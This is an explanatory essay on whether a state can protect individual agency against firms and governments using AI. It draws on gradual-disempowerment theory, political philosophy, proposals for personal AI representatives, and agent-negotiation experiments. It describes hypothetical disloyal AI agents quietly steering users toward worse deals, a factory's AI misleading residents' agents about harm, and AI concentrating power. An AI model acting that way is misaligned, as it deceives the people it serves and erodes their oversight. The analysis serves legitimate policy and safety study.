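# Can the state protect individual agency against concentrated corporate and technological power?

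## The question and the ideas behind it

Individual agency is a person's ability to pursue their own ends and to influence the decisions that govern their life. Firms and governments have always been able to limit it, but they have also needed people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. Some researchers expect that need to shrink as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over human work, and most people's influence to shrink with it. One proposed remedy is a state committed to empowering its citizens. The main objection is that such a state may be no safer than the firms. Companies can capture it, meaning that they steer public policy towards their own interests and away from the public's. The state may also stop needing its citizens, and it can use the same technology to dominate them.

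An insurance dispute in Pennsylvania illustrates the problem. Joani Reisen had taken Concerta, a drug for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for more than a decade when her insurer, Independence Blue Cross, refused to keep covering it. According to Delco Today's *Delaware County Woman Uses AI to Appeal Health Insurance Denial* (2025), the insurer called the drug "experimental" and wanted her to take a generic, which Reisen said did not work. For her third appeal, she used Counterforce Health, a free AI service trained, according to Moneywise, on tens of thousands of successful appeals. It produced an 11-page letter with supporting research, which Reisen sent to the state's external review panel. The panel decided in her favour.

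How much the AI contributed is uncertain. Reisen said she could never have put the research together herself, especially without her medication. The insurer said that a reviewer had overlooked her ADHD diagnosis and that AI had not influenced the final decision, according to iHeart's *Woman Uses AI To Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). On either account, she needed someone with the power to overrule the insurer. The US government's *External Review* page on HealthCare.gov explains that insurers must by law accept the external reviewer's decision. The reviewer has at most 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases, and the patient pays no more than $25. Pennsylvania's reviewers have reversed 655 of 1,353 denials since 2024, according to MyChesCo's *Nearly Half of Denied Health Claims Overturned in Pa*.

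The news accounts give no evidence that Independence Blue Cross used AI against Reisen, but many insurers use it and can spend far more on it than a patient can. In a survey of 93 insurers cited in KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), 84% reported using AI or machine learning. UnitedHealth, the country's biggest health insurer, plans to invest $3 billion in AI in 2026 and 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth's $3 Billion AI Push Has Bots Calling Doctors* (2026). The law professor Michelle Mello and three Stanford colleagues warn that patients who cannot learn why an algorithm produced a denial will struggle to challenge it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. They also think AI could help patients by drafting appeals and identifying the denials most likely to be overturned.

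The state's help has large gaps. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports a survey in which 21% of working-age adults with private insurance said that they or a relative had been denied coverage in the past year. Only about half of them appealed, and many of the rest thought an appeal would make no difference or doubted that they had the right to one. Federal rules also restrict external review mostly to denials on medical grounds, which made up 5% of all denials in one study. The government also uses the technology itself. KFF describes a federal pilot in six states in which AI companies help decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, will approve certain services in advance. Efforts to find out how those tools work have ended in litigation.

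### Influence and welfare

Agency, as used here, is how far a person directs their own life and can affect the decisions of others that shape it. It differs from welfare, which is how well the person's life goes. If Independence Blue Cross had approved every prescription, Reisen would have been better off but would have had no more say over her treatment. Residents of a comfortable nursing home may have good food and attentive doctors but no voice in when they eat or who may visit. A poor tenant with a vote, a union card and access to a court has fewer comforts than they do but more influence.

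Someone who cares only about welfare can fairly ask why influence matters when people are already well provided for. One reason is that people rely on influence when the provision stops, as Reisen did after ten years of approvals. Many people also value having a say for its own sake, though that value is harder to prove to someone who doesn't share it.

Agency has to include what people can do jointly, through a party, a union or a class action, as well as what each person can do by choosing, refusing or appealing. A single vote almost never decides an election, so if agency meant the power to change an outcome alone, hardly anyone would have much of it.

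### Gradual disempowerment

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Scenarios of AI catastrophe usually involve AI systems suddenly outmanoeuvring the people in charge of them, but gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to plot against anyone. A firm replaces some of its staff with AI because the AI is cheaper or better. Its competitors do the same, since a firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty will lose business to those that do not. Government offices, armies and studios face similar pressure, and AI even competes with human friends. Each replacement can be sensible for whoever makes it, but together they reduce people's influence.

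The argument depends on a distinction between two ways people keep institutions serving their interests. Explicit control is deliberate action, such as voting, suing, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is an institution's tendency to serve people because it needs their work, taxes, obedience or military service. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to want its citizens healthy and employed, whoever wins the election, and one that needs conscripts has a reason to keep their families reasonably content.

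AI threatens implicit alignment directly, because an institution that can use machines to do its work has less reason to look after people. This in turn weakens explicit control, since a strike has no force if the employer can do without the strikers, and voters will find it hard to supervise a bureaucracy whose decisions they can no longer follow. Losses in one field also carry over to others, because whoever holds economic power can use it to shape culture and law, and a changed culture alters what people demand of the economy and the law. The nearest existing parallel is rentier states, which rely mainly on income such as oil revenue and little on taxes from their citizens.

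Not everyone accepts that this is a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats it as a useful way to look at two more familiar risks: AI systems with the wrong goals, and a small group of people gaining power over the rest. The objection is that if AI systems faithfully serve their owners, some humans remain in control. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that humanity as a whole will lose power, but it is much less reassuring for people outside the small group of owners, as most would be.

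People disagree even more about what might stop the process. Kulveit (2025) concluded in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that even giving each person a loyal AI would not be enough without "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". Both the hope that a powerful state will protect the weak and the doubts about it are much older than AI.

### Four older ideas about power and protection

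In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of why people accept a common power. He started from the rough equality of people, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. Without a common power, each has reason to strike first, and nobody can safely be the first to keep a promise, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated. Hobbes's solution is for everyone to agree with everyone else to obey a sovereign who can punish those who break their word.

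Hobbes's starting point, that people are roughly equal, fits modern firms badly, because a patient is far weaker than an insurer. His remedy fits better, since a binding external review is a small version of the enforcement power he called for. But Hobbes wanted the sovereign's power to be almost unlimited, and he offered subjects two main reassurances: that bad government is still better than civil war, and that a monarch's riches, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength and reputation of his subjects". The second reassurance appeals to implicit alignment, and it fails if a ruler can draw riches and strength from machines. John Locke was unpersuaded. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he compared an absolute ruler to a lion, and mocked the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

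The economist John Kenneth Galbraith looked for a check on private power that did not depend on a powerful state. By 1952, when he published *American Capitalism*, a few large producers dominated many American industries and had considerable control over their prices. Galbraith argued that power on one side of a market tends to provoke power on the other. Workers form unions against large employers, and retail chains bargain down the prices of large manufacturers. He called power that limits another body's power in this way countervailing power. It does not always arise without help, because the weaker side needs "a certain minimum opportunity and capacity for organization". Where that was missing, Galbraith wanted the government to help, as American law had helped unions and farmers. On this view, the state can make it easier for citizens to confront a firm together, as well as confronting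 the firm itself.

George Stigler, a fellow economist, objected in 1954 that two powerful organizations bargaining with each other might simply divide the gains of monopoly between them. Galbraith had already conceded part of this, writing that during inflation employers and unions can agree on higher wages and leave customers to pay for them. Similarly, a bargain between a state and a large firm may do nothing for anyone else.

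In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains what is wrong with depending on a powerful party that happens to behave well, which neither Hobbes nor Galbraith does. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly not free, because the slave still lives at the master's mercy and has to keep the master happy. If freedom were the absence of interference, the slave would be free for as long as the kindness lasted. Pettit instead defines freedom as the absence of domination, which is subjection to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses it.

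Pettit distinguishes two sources of domination: *dominium*, the power of private parties, such as a master over a slave or an employer over a worker with nowhere else to go, and *imperium*, the power of the state. A government may need considerable force to end *dominium*, and that force can become a source of domination itself. Pettit accepts state interference provided that the people subject to it can control it. Such control requires the rule of law, a division of powers and contestation, meaning the chance to challenge a decision before someone who can change it.

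Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of this theory, reply that a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is, and that a power nobody will ever use takes away very little. A government might build a system that can monitor every citizen and sincerely promise not to abuse it. If the promise is reliable, Carter and Kramer can regard the loss of freedom as slight, but Pettit can do so only if citizens have some way to hold the government to its promise.

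In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson base a theory of history on the tension between protection and control. They rate countries on the power of the state and the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and push back. A state that is too weak, an "absent Leviathan", leaves people exposed to feuds, local bosses and oppressive custom, while a state that society is too weak to check is a "despotic" Leviathan. Liberty survives in a corridor between the two, where the state and society keep growing in response to each other, so that a very capable government need not escape control. They call this mutual growth the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

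AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that meets or exceeds human ability on all decision-making tasks. AGI could make government surveillance and control far more effective. If it spreads quickly among firms and other private groups, the government may become unable to govern them. Bullock and colleagues also point to a change inside the state, as agencies automate judgements that officials used to make. The corridor is a broad historical picture and offers no way to measure how close a country is to the edge. It also assumes that society can keep pace with the state, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

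### Capacity, motive, effect and restraint

Together these ideas suggest four questions to put to any state that claims to protect its citizens' agency.

Hobbes's concern is capacity, or whether the state can make powerful firms comply. A state may lack that power even when it wants to act. Illinois, for example, allows only a "clinical peer" to issue a denial on grounds of medical necessity, and forbids insurers to leave that decision to an algorithm alone. But as KFF explains, federal law generally exempts employers' self-insured plans from state insurance rules, and most workers with employer coverage belong to such a plan.

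A government's motive for protecting its citizens affects how long the protection lasts, even though different motives can produce measures that look identical at first. A government may act for its citizens because it fears losing their votes, needs their taxes, or has officials who believe in the cause. It may also restrain a firm simply because the firm has become a rival. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI is most likely to weaken the motives that depend on the government needing its people.

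A state action increases individual agency if people can do things afterwards that they could not do before. A fine may punish a company severely but leave its customers with the same choices. Lower prices improve people's welfare without giving them more say. A right of appeal does increase a person's agency, but by less than one would expect from the law if half of those entitled to appeal never do.

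Finally, Locke and Pettit put the most emphasis on restraint, or who can stop or correct the state. Courts, elections, a free press and rival agencies can all do this, provided that at least one of them can reverse a decision and that an ordinary person can start that process.

A state can do well on one of these and badly on another because they require different things, which sometimes conflict. The powers a state uses to control a firm, such as seizing records, issuing orders and imposing penalties, work just as well against a private citizen, so capacity without restraint leaves people dominated by the state instead of the firm. Restraint can also limit capacity, because the courts and procedures that let a citizen fight the government are open to firms too, and a firm with good lawyers can use them to delay a rule for years. Nor do a government's motives determine its effect on people's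 freedom. A well-meaning government can pass a law that changes nothing, while one thinking only of its own position can break up a monopoly and leave people freer than it intended.

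## The proposal that personal AI needs a state behind it

Joani Reisen needed both an AI service and a state panel to win her appeal. Some researchers think much better versions of the AI service could provide most of the protection for people's influence. They propose personal AI representatives, which are AI systems that negotiate, advise or act for one person and are loyal to that person. Kulveit also wants people to have such representatives but thinks they will fall behind without a state's support.

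### Kulveit's argument

The argument that Kulveit gave in June 2025 has seven steps:

1. Individuals are not the only parties with goals. Firms and states pursue goals of their own.
2. If individuals get AI representatives, firms and states will get them too.
3. Firms and states will have stronger representatives, because they can spend more on computation.
4. When interests conflict, the party with the stronger representative will usually win.
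5. Even if all representatives were equally capable, those of one firm would coordinate more easily than those of millions of separate people.
6. Personal representatives alone will therefore not stop individuals from losing influence.
7. People therefore need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens".

Kulveit illustrates the first step with a hypothetical split in which individuals hold 60% of the agency in the world, corporations 20% and states 20%. If only individuals gained AI representatives, their share would rise, but Kulveit thinks it would be strange to expect AI systems loyal to each of us and none loyal to the AI companies or the US government. If all three gained in proportion, the split would not change. Large firms can already hire better lawyers than their customers can, so the argument needs a reason why AI would make things worse.

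For Kulveit, the reason is that a firm today has to rely on the brains of its staff. It can hire a cleverer lawyer than its customer can, but not one far beyond human ability, so the customer sometimes outwits the firm. The firm also has to spread its thinking over many people, which slows decisions and loses information. AI would remove both limits, because a firm could buy as much computation as a case was worth and its AI systems could share what they knew. Individuals would gain less, because each person's brain is already good at directing that one person. Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to a corporate one running at full power.

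The fourth step is the least certain, as Kulveit partly concedes. No established theory explains how differences in cognitive power affect what two parties can agree on. ACS, Kulveit's research group, tried to study the question by having AI systems bargain with each other, but cut the work almost to nothing for lack of money. Other researchers have since begun to measure such contests. The advantage of extra intelligence probably depends on the kind of dispute. A brilliant legal brief will not help an insurer much if the contract plainly covers the drug. Intelligence should matter more when the insurer drafts the contract or lobbies over the rules for appeals, because it has more options and less is already settled. If so, personal representatives would do better at using clear rights than at arguing over what those rights should be.

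The fifth step would hold even if everyone had the same model. A firm can give all its AI systems one goal, whereas personal representatives take on the differing goals of their users. Suppose the tenants of a building could defeat a rent increase by all refusing to pay it. The landlord privately offers a discount to any tenant who stops refusing, and each representative, acting for its own tenant, has a reason to accept. This is a collective action problem, and a more capable representative might only find the discount sooner. A commenter on Kulveit's post replied that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. That would help tenants who all want lower rents, but it would be less help to citizens who disagree about what they want.

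Kulveit calls the need for a state a "current best guess". Kulveit is also clear that personal representatives are worth having, because without them only firms and states would be well represented.

### Krier's case for bargaining

Séb Krier, who leads a policy development team at Google DeepMind, expects far more from personal AI. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), written in a personal capacity, is about externalities, which are the effects of one party's actions on others, such as a factory's smoke on its neighbours. Governments usually respond with bans, limits or taxes. Krier objects that officials cannot know what each affected person would tolerate, and that special interests learn to exploit the rules. He would prefer the parties to bargain, an idea he takes from the economist Ronald Coase.

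In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that when a factory harms its neighbours, the problem has "a reciprocal nature", because protecting the neighbours harms the factory. Someone has to decide which harm to allow, and he thought people misunderstand that choice when they ask only how to restrain the factory. The Coase theorem, which other economists drew from this paper, states that if bargaining costs nothing and rights are clear, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start. An outcome is efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. In practice, bargaining has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal.

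Krier's main example of a coalition is a town of 10,000 residents whose local factory wants to increase its emissions. The residents' AI agents would band together "in a nanosecond" and announce a collective price for accepting the pollution. Krier doesn't specify the price, but to take an invented figure, if the extra smoke did $300 of harm a year to each resident, the total harm would be $3 million a year. The outcome would then depend on how much the factory would gain and on whether it starts with the right to pollute or the residents start with the right to prevent it.

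| | The factory would gain $5 million | The factory would gain $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Residents have a right to clean air | The factory pays them between $3 million and $5 million, and emissions rise | The factory cannot meet their price, and emissions do not rise |
| The factory has a right to emit | Stopping it would cost residents more than the harm, so emissions rise and they receive nothing | Residents pay the factory between $2 million and $3 million, and emissions do not rise |

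Within each column, emissions are the same whoever holds the right, as the theorem predicts. Now suppose the residents hold the right, the factory would gain $5 million, and reaching an agreement with each resident costs $250. Bargaining would cost $2.5 million in total, more than the $2 million the deal would create, so the deal doesn't happen. If AI agents cut the cost to $1 per resident, the deal becomes worthwhile. Krier thinks AGI could do this for countless disputes that now end in blunt rules or political fights.

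Residents with a right to clean air and an easy way to act together could name their price for accepting the factory's smoke, a matter that a planning office might otherwise decide for them. If the factory holds the right, residents have a say only if they can pay for it. Krier accepts that the choice of starting rights is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. He also accepts that wealth affects the result, since a poor farmer who needs cash may sell a right cheaply. Even with perfect bargaining, the same smoke would therefore be cheaper to release over a poor town than a rich one. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would use a different kind of negotiation that gives everyone equal weight regardless of wealth.

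Holdouts are another difficulty, because a single resident could demand a fortune. For homeowners facing a developer, Krier suggests a voluntary bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same payment. Krier expects members to be honest, since exaggerating could prevent a deal. But equal payments are a problem when the amounts people would accept differ widely. If most residents near the factory would accept $300 and the parents of a child with asthma want $5,000, then paying everyone enough to satisfy the parents costs $50 million. If the club settles for less, the family is exposed to the smoke without having agreed to it.

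Krier also wants people who keep naming extreme prices to lose voting weight or pay a tax on the price they claim, and groups that block a project to compensate those who lose out as a result. Both rules need a body that can enforce them on people who refuse to join, which a voluntary club cannot do. Residents who have to pay the factory to stop also need such a body, since each can hope that the others will pay.

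### What Krier leaves to the state

Krier says that the state must remain. Courts have to enforce the agents' contracts, or the factory could promise to pay and then refuse. The state also defines property and constitutional rights and enforces the criminal law. Bargaining can't prevent some dangers, such as a person intent on releasing a deadly pathogen, so the state has to forbid and prevent such acts. Krier describes the state's role as changing from "central planner" to "framework guarantor", and expects the state to become much leaner.

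The state would also have new duties. To ensure that poor people are not left without good agents, Krier suggests vouchers modelled on those that let Swedish families choose a school at public expense. The vouchers would be generous for democratic decisions, healthcare or education, but would not cover parking disputes. Alternatively, the government could give everyone a basic allowance of computing power to use as they like. Krier compares this support to the public defenders who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer.

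A state with these duties might employ fewer people than today's, but its courts would need enough power to hold large firms to millions of small contracts while the firms used their own AI systems to look for ways out. Making bargaining easier may also create new problems. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI agents lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting but can also cause congestion and make prices harder to understand. It treats the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. One reader of Krier's essay gave the example of job applicants using AI to send customised CVs in bulk, which makes it harder to match people with jobs. Employers used to learn something about applicants from the effort they put into applying. A factory could likewise receive thousands of automated claims and struggle to tell which households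 its smoke reaches.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The political Coase theorem applies the same reasoning to government. If there are no transaction costs, people should agree on efficient policies however bargaining power is divided among them. But like Hobbes's sovereign, a government can enforce other people's agreements while no higher authority can force it to keep its own. A court can make the factory pay the residents, but the government could grant residents the right to clean air, wait for the factory to pay them, and then tax the payment away or give the right to the factory.

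Citizens may also be unable to commit to their promises to a ruler. A ruler might be willing to give up power in return for a generous pension, and the citizens might gladly pay it. But once the ruler has stepped down, nothing compels the citizens to keep paying. A ruler who foresees this will keep power, even though both sides would have preferred the deal.

A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the view that commitment matters. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to bind themselves, even if some players could commit themselves more than others, and even if they had to redistribute political power to use those ways. However, the experimenters could supply the means of commitment themselves, and nobody outside a real state can easily do that for it.

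Krier accepts that "the sovereign can always renege" and offers two countermeasures. The first is to put agents' deals on public record with clear prices, which makes it harder for a government to hide that it has taken property or accepted a bribe. The second is to build AI into government, with automated audits, continuous tracking of public spending, and systems that look for corruption and capture.

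Both countermeasures depend on someone who can act on the information. A public record of a broken promise threatens a government that can lose an election or a court case much more than one that controls the courts and the vote. An automated auditor is only as independent as the people who can rewrite its instructions or switch it off. Existing democracies do bind themselves to some extent, as when a government loses a lawsuit and pays. AI representatives could strengthen this commitment by making it cheaper to sue, but they could not create it where the government has no reason to obey the judge.

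Krier's case is stronger on capture. The economist Holcombe (2018) links capture to transaction costs, which keep people from bargaining with those who use the political system to benefit themselves at others' expense. A developer, for instance, can follow every meeting of a planning committee, but few of the people affected by the committee's decisions can. If their AI agents could follow the meetings and organise a response within hours, the developer would lose part of that advantage. Lower transaction costs would therefore address the cause of capture, but a government could still break its promises.

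### Who would supply the representatives?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more direct case for personal AI in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). The "intelligence curse" is the concern that most people will lose power once their labour is no longer valuable. Greenblatt argues that good AI representatives would mostly solve this problem if people had them early enough. He doubts that the process would disempower all humans, but considers it quite plausible that a small group would end up with much of the power. The post offers "quick guesses" after about an hour and a half of work.

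Greenblatt wants representatives to help people keep the power they already have. They would invest a person's savings as skilfully as anyone else's, and warn people when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. They would also point out when a person seemed to be making a mistake by that person's own standards. This mainly protects people who still have some power. Another commenter asked what a representative could do for a manual worker whom robots already outperformed and who had nothing left to bargain with.

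Greenblatt proposes "mandatory interoperability" to make loyal representatives available. AI companies would have to give other firms deep enough access to retrain their models, and those firms would compete to offer the version most loyal to its user. Independent inspectors could check that the AI companies provide this access, or secure third parties could hold copies of the models and provide it instead. The AI companies could still earn roughly as much, but would lose much of their control over how the models behave. Greenblatt compares the idea to separating telephone networks from the services that run on them. Further safeguards would have to prevent misuse, such as using the models for help with biological weapons.

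Greenblatt also favours making the public more aware of AI through transparency and demonstrations of what it can do. More frequent releases would help with this and would narrow the gap between the models people can use and the ones companies keep to themselves. That gap matters a great deal to Kulveit's third step. One critic objected that retraining rights alone would neither reduce the AI companies' profits nor end their head start with the most advanced models. Frequent releases would shorten that head start.

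Krier relies more on the market, expecting users to abandon a disloyal agent because switching costs would be close to zero. But users have to notice the disloyalty first. An agent that steered its user towards a slightly worse insurance plan might go undetected for years, because the user hired it to avoid comparing the plans. Interoperability would give users more suppliers to choose from, and independent tests could help them choose. However, Greenblatt needs regulation or a strong industry norm to get interoperability, and a firm with much to lose is unlikely to follow a norm for long unless a government backs it.

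A commenter on Greenblatt's post questioned whether any supplier could be trusted. Someone would have to train loyal models for everyone and pay to run them, even for people with no economic value to the payer. Powerful groups would see such a system as a threat and try to take it over. A government might require every representative to put the law before its user, which could seem reasonable, and then rewrite the law as it pleased. This last objection also applies to Krier's proposal, which lets an agent do for its user only what the law allows.

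Another commenter replied that "the powers that be" are not a single group. Parties, agencies and companies want different things, and some would defend the system while others tried to corrupt it. The reply shows that a takeover is not inevitable, but if every major party and company would prefer more obedient representatives, their disagreements on other matters will not help the user.

A reader of Kulveit's post suggested going further and having the government assign every citizen an equally powerful AI, which the citizen could adjust to their own values. These AIs would represent the citizens in something like a giant parliament, debating under fixed rules. The reader argued that the government would also have to ban private alternatives, because otherwise wealthy people would buy more AI systems, and smarter and faster ones, while reckless people would gain an advantage by supervising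 theirs less.

This proposal addresses two of Kulveit's steps. It makes citizens' representatives equal to one another and gives them a place to coordinate. The citizens themselves would still be unequal because, as another commenter observed, rich people can use equally intelligent advice to pursue strategies that require capital. The larger problem is that one body would choose the model, run it, write the rules of debate and outlaw competing models. A hidden bias would affect every citizen at once, and nobody would have an independent model to detect it with. In Pettit's terms, unless citizens could inspect the system and challenge how it was run, the government would dominate them even if it never tampered with anything.

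Krier's vouchers would reduce that danger by letting people choose their supplier, but the rich could then add their own money and buy something better, so more independence could mean less equality. The comparison with public defenders suggests a partial solution. Governments already pay lawyers to oppose them in court, and this works because the lawyers owe a duty to their clients and the judges do not answer to the prosecutor. The solution is only partial because a government can still cut the public defenders' budget, even if it cannot give them orders.

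### Where the two sides differ

Krier and Kulveit may want a state of similar size, although Krier criticises central planning and Kulveit calls for a Leviathan. Krier's state enforces contracts, defines rights, prevents catastrophes and probably pays for agents. Kulveit asks for "institutional structures designed to preserve and enhance individual agency", which could describe the same functions. They differ on AI and on where citizens' strength comes from.

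Krier and Kulveit disagree first about how much unequal AI matters. Krier expects the cost of agents to fall towards zero and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison suits tasks that need only a good enough agent, such as checking a lease for illegal terms. It is less convincing when two sides are competing. Suppose the factory's AI is much better at estimating damage to health, and it persuades the residents' agents that the smoke will cost each person $100 a year instead of $300. The residents coordinate perfectly and settle for $1.5 million, believing they have made a profit when they have actually lost $1.5 million. Kulveit's concern applies to this bargain even though transaction costs are almost zero.

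They also differ on whether people's agents can act together. Krier's residents only need to agree on a price, and money is easy to divide. Agents would find it harder to settle a dispute over what a school should teach, where one side's gain may be the other's loss and no payment seems appropriate. Krier admits that agents could help minorities hold majorities hostage, but treats this as a problem that better-designed institutions can solve.

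Their deepest disagreement is that Krier expects well-represented citizens to keep the state honest, while Kulveit expects the state to keep citizens from being overpowered. Yet each position relies on part of the other. Krier's citizens can't supervise the state until it gives them enforceable rights and gives the poorer ones vouchers. Kulveit's state needs a reason to side with its citizens, and the most obvious reason is that they can force it to, but Kulveit expects them to lose that kind of power.

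### Does Kulveit's conclusion follow?

If stronger AI usually wins, Kulveit's first six steps make a good case that personal representatives are not enough, but the seventh step needs two further premises.

One claim is that only a state would be enough. People could instead pool their representatives in unions, consumer associations or cooperatives, a new form of Galbraith's countervailing power. Kulveit's wording, "something like a state", leaves some room for this, and a footnote to the post recommends advancing AI that helps people coordinate. But a voluntary association cannot force a firm to open its records or obey a ruling, and it cannot make free riders contribute, so it is reasonable to think that at least some of the work requires a body that can compel people and firms.

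The other missing premise, that something keeps the state on its citizens' side, is much harder to supply. Kulveit's first step lists states alongside firms as parties with their own goals, so the next four steps apply to states too. A government will have stronger AI than its citizens and will coordinate it more easily, so by the same reasoning it should gain influence at their expense. Kulveit avoids this result by specifying a state that is "aligned with empowering its citizens". The conclusion is plausible as a description of what people would need, but Kulveit doesn't explain how a state would become or stay aligned, which is the most difficult part of putting it into practice.

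One possible answer is goodwill. A commenter suggested that people could live well without power, much as pets do, if AI systems truly valued human welfare. That life might be comfortable, but people would have no agency and would be as dependent as the slave of Pettit's kindly master. Implicit alignment is a more familiar answer, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken it.

Elections and courts remain, and they work better when people can follow what the government is doing and afford to challenge it. Personal representatives could help with both, so Kulveit's proposal may need personal AI as much as personal AI needs the state. Greenblatt wants people to negotiate while they still have power. A government that still depends on its citizens could be made to accept independent suppliers of AI, guaranteed funding and a right to sue, but it would have less reason to keep those promises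 once it no longer depended on its citizens.

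## Experiments with AI agents that act for different people

Kulveit argues that the party with the stronger AI usually wins, and that AI systems acting for separate people coordinate badly. Researchers can already test these two steps of the argument. Their experiments use AI agents, which are systems built on a large language model (LLM) that carry out tasks without asking for approval at each step.

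### Do people with weaker AI get worse deals?

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran a small market among its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they liked to bargain. Each employee then had a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised items on the office messaging system, haggled and closed deals, and the employees could not step in. Afterwards the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

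The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5, and no participant knew about the difference. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, but participants did not learn which until the end. Because chance decided who had the weaker model, differences in the owners' goods or toughness are unlikely to explain the results.

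In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Those are sizeable amounts in a market where half the deals were for $12 or less. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

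Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimate, probably because it compares all the deals in each group, whatever was sold. The estimate is the better measure because it compares prices for the same item. But Anthropic acknowledges that the estimate could overstate Opus's skill at bargaining if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

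Participants did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. But participants could see their results from all four markets when they answered, while a customer in a real market would see only one. If people struggle to tell a weak agent from a strong one, they will probably also struggle to spot disloyal agents, which Krier relies on users to abandon.

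Agents whose owners told them to bargain aggressively did not sell more items or pay less. They sold at higher prices, but mostly because they asked for more. In this market, at least, people could not make up for a weaker model by giving it better instructions.

Project Deal involved friendly colleagues. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated something closer to a customer facing a company, using models that are now old. An AI buyer with a fixed budget bargained with an AI merchant over cars, electronics and homes. Both knew the retail price, but only the merchant knew the wholesale cost. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker models took in 7% to 14% less.

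The merchant's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's model did. When the merchant used GPT-3.5, the best and worst buyers got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. When the buyer used GPT-3.5, the most and least generous merchants gave discounts 14.9 points apart. If real shopping works the same way, vouchers for better agents would help customers less than Krier hopes, because the price would depend mostly on the merchant's model.

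Some weak agents also made obvious mistakes. A small model from the Chinese company Alibaba exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Such errors were most common when the budget was low. Other agents revealed a generous budget when the merchant asked, then accepted a price above retail.

### A bigger total or a bigger share

A more capable agent might help both sides by finding a better deal, or it might help its user at the other side's expense. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) separated these effects in 9,840 negotiations between agents using models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. They had to agree on a quantity, which determined the total profit, and a payment, which determined how they split it.

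Better models mainly increased the total profit. The strongest group of models captured 98.9% of the available profit and the weakest 91.0%. Capability accounted for 66% of the variation in total profit that the experiment's design could explain, but only 8% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided it. The choice of provider affected the division more. When leading models from three companies negotiated, swapping the buyer and seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Alibaba's leading model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the other two.

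The 8% figure comes from negotiations in which the same model played both sides, so neither had an advantage. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Kulveit. The design explained only about 15% of the variation in how the profit was divided. When Liang and Xu paired a stronger OpenAI model with a weaker one, the stronger model took more in either role. As a buyer facing the weaker model, it got 52% of the profit, while the weaker model got 42% in the same position.

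Patience affected how the agents split the profit more than capability or provider did. Patience here meant how slowly a deal lost value for an agent with each round of delay, and each agent knew how patient the other was. When the two OpenAI models bargained with each other, buyers got about 67% of the profit if the seller was much less patient and about 26% if the buyer was much less patient. Similarly, someone who needs a drug this week is in a weaker position than an insurer that can wait, and a better model does not remove that disadvantage.

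The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19% of negotiations, and the strongest never did. This gives Krier's position some support, because giving everyone a competent agent could prevent the most obvious losses, even if some agents remained better than others.

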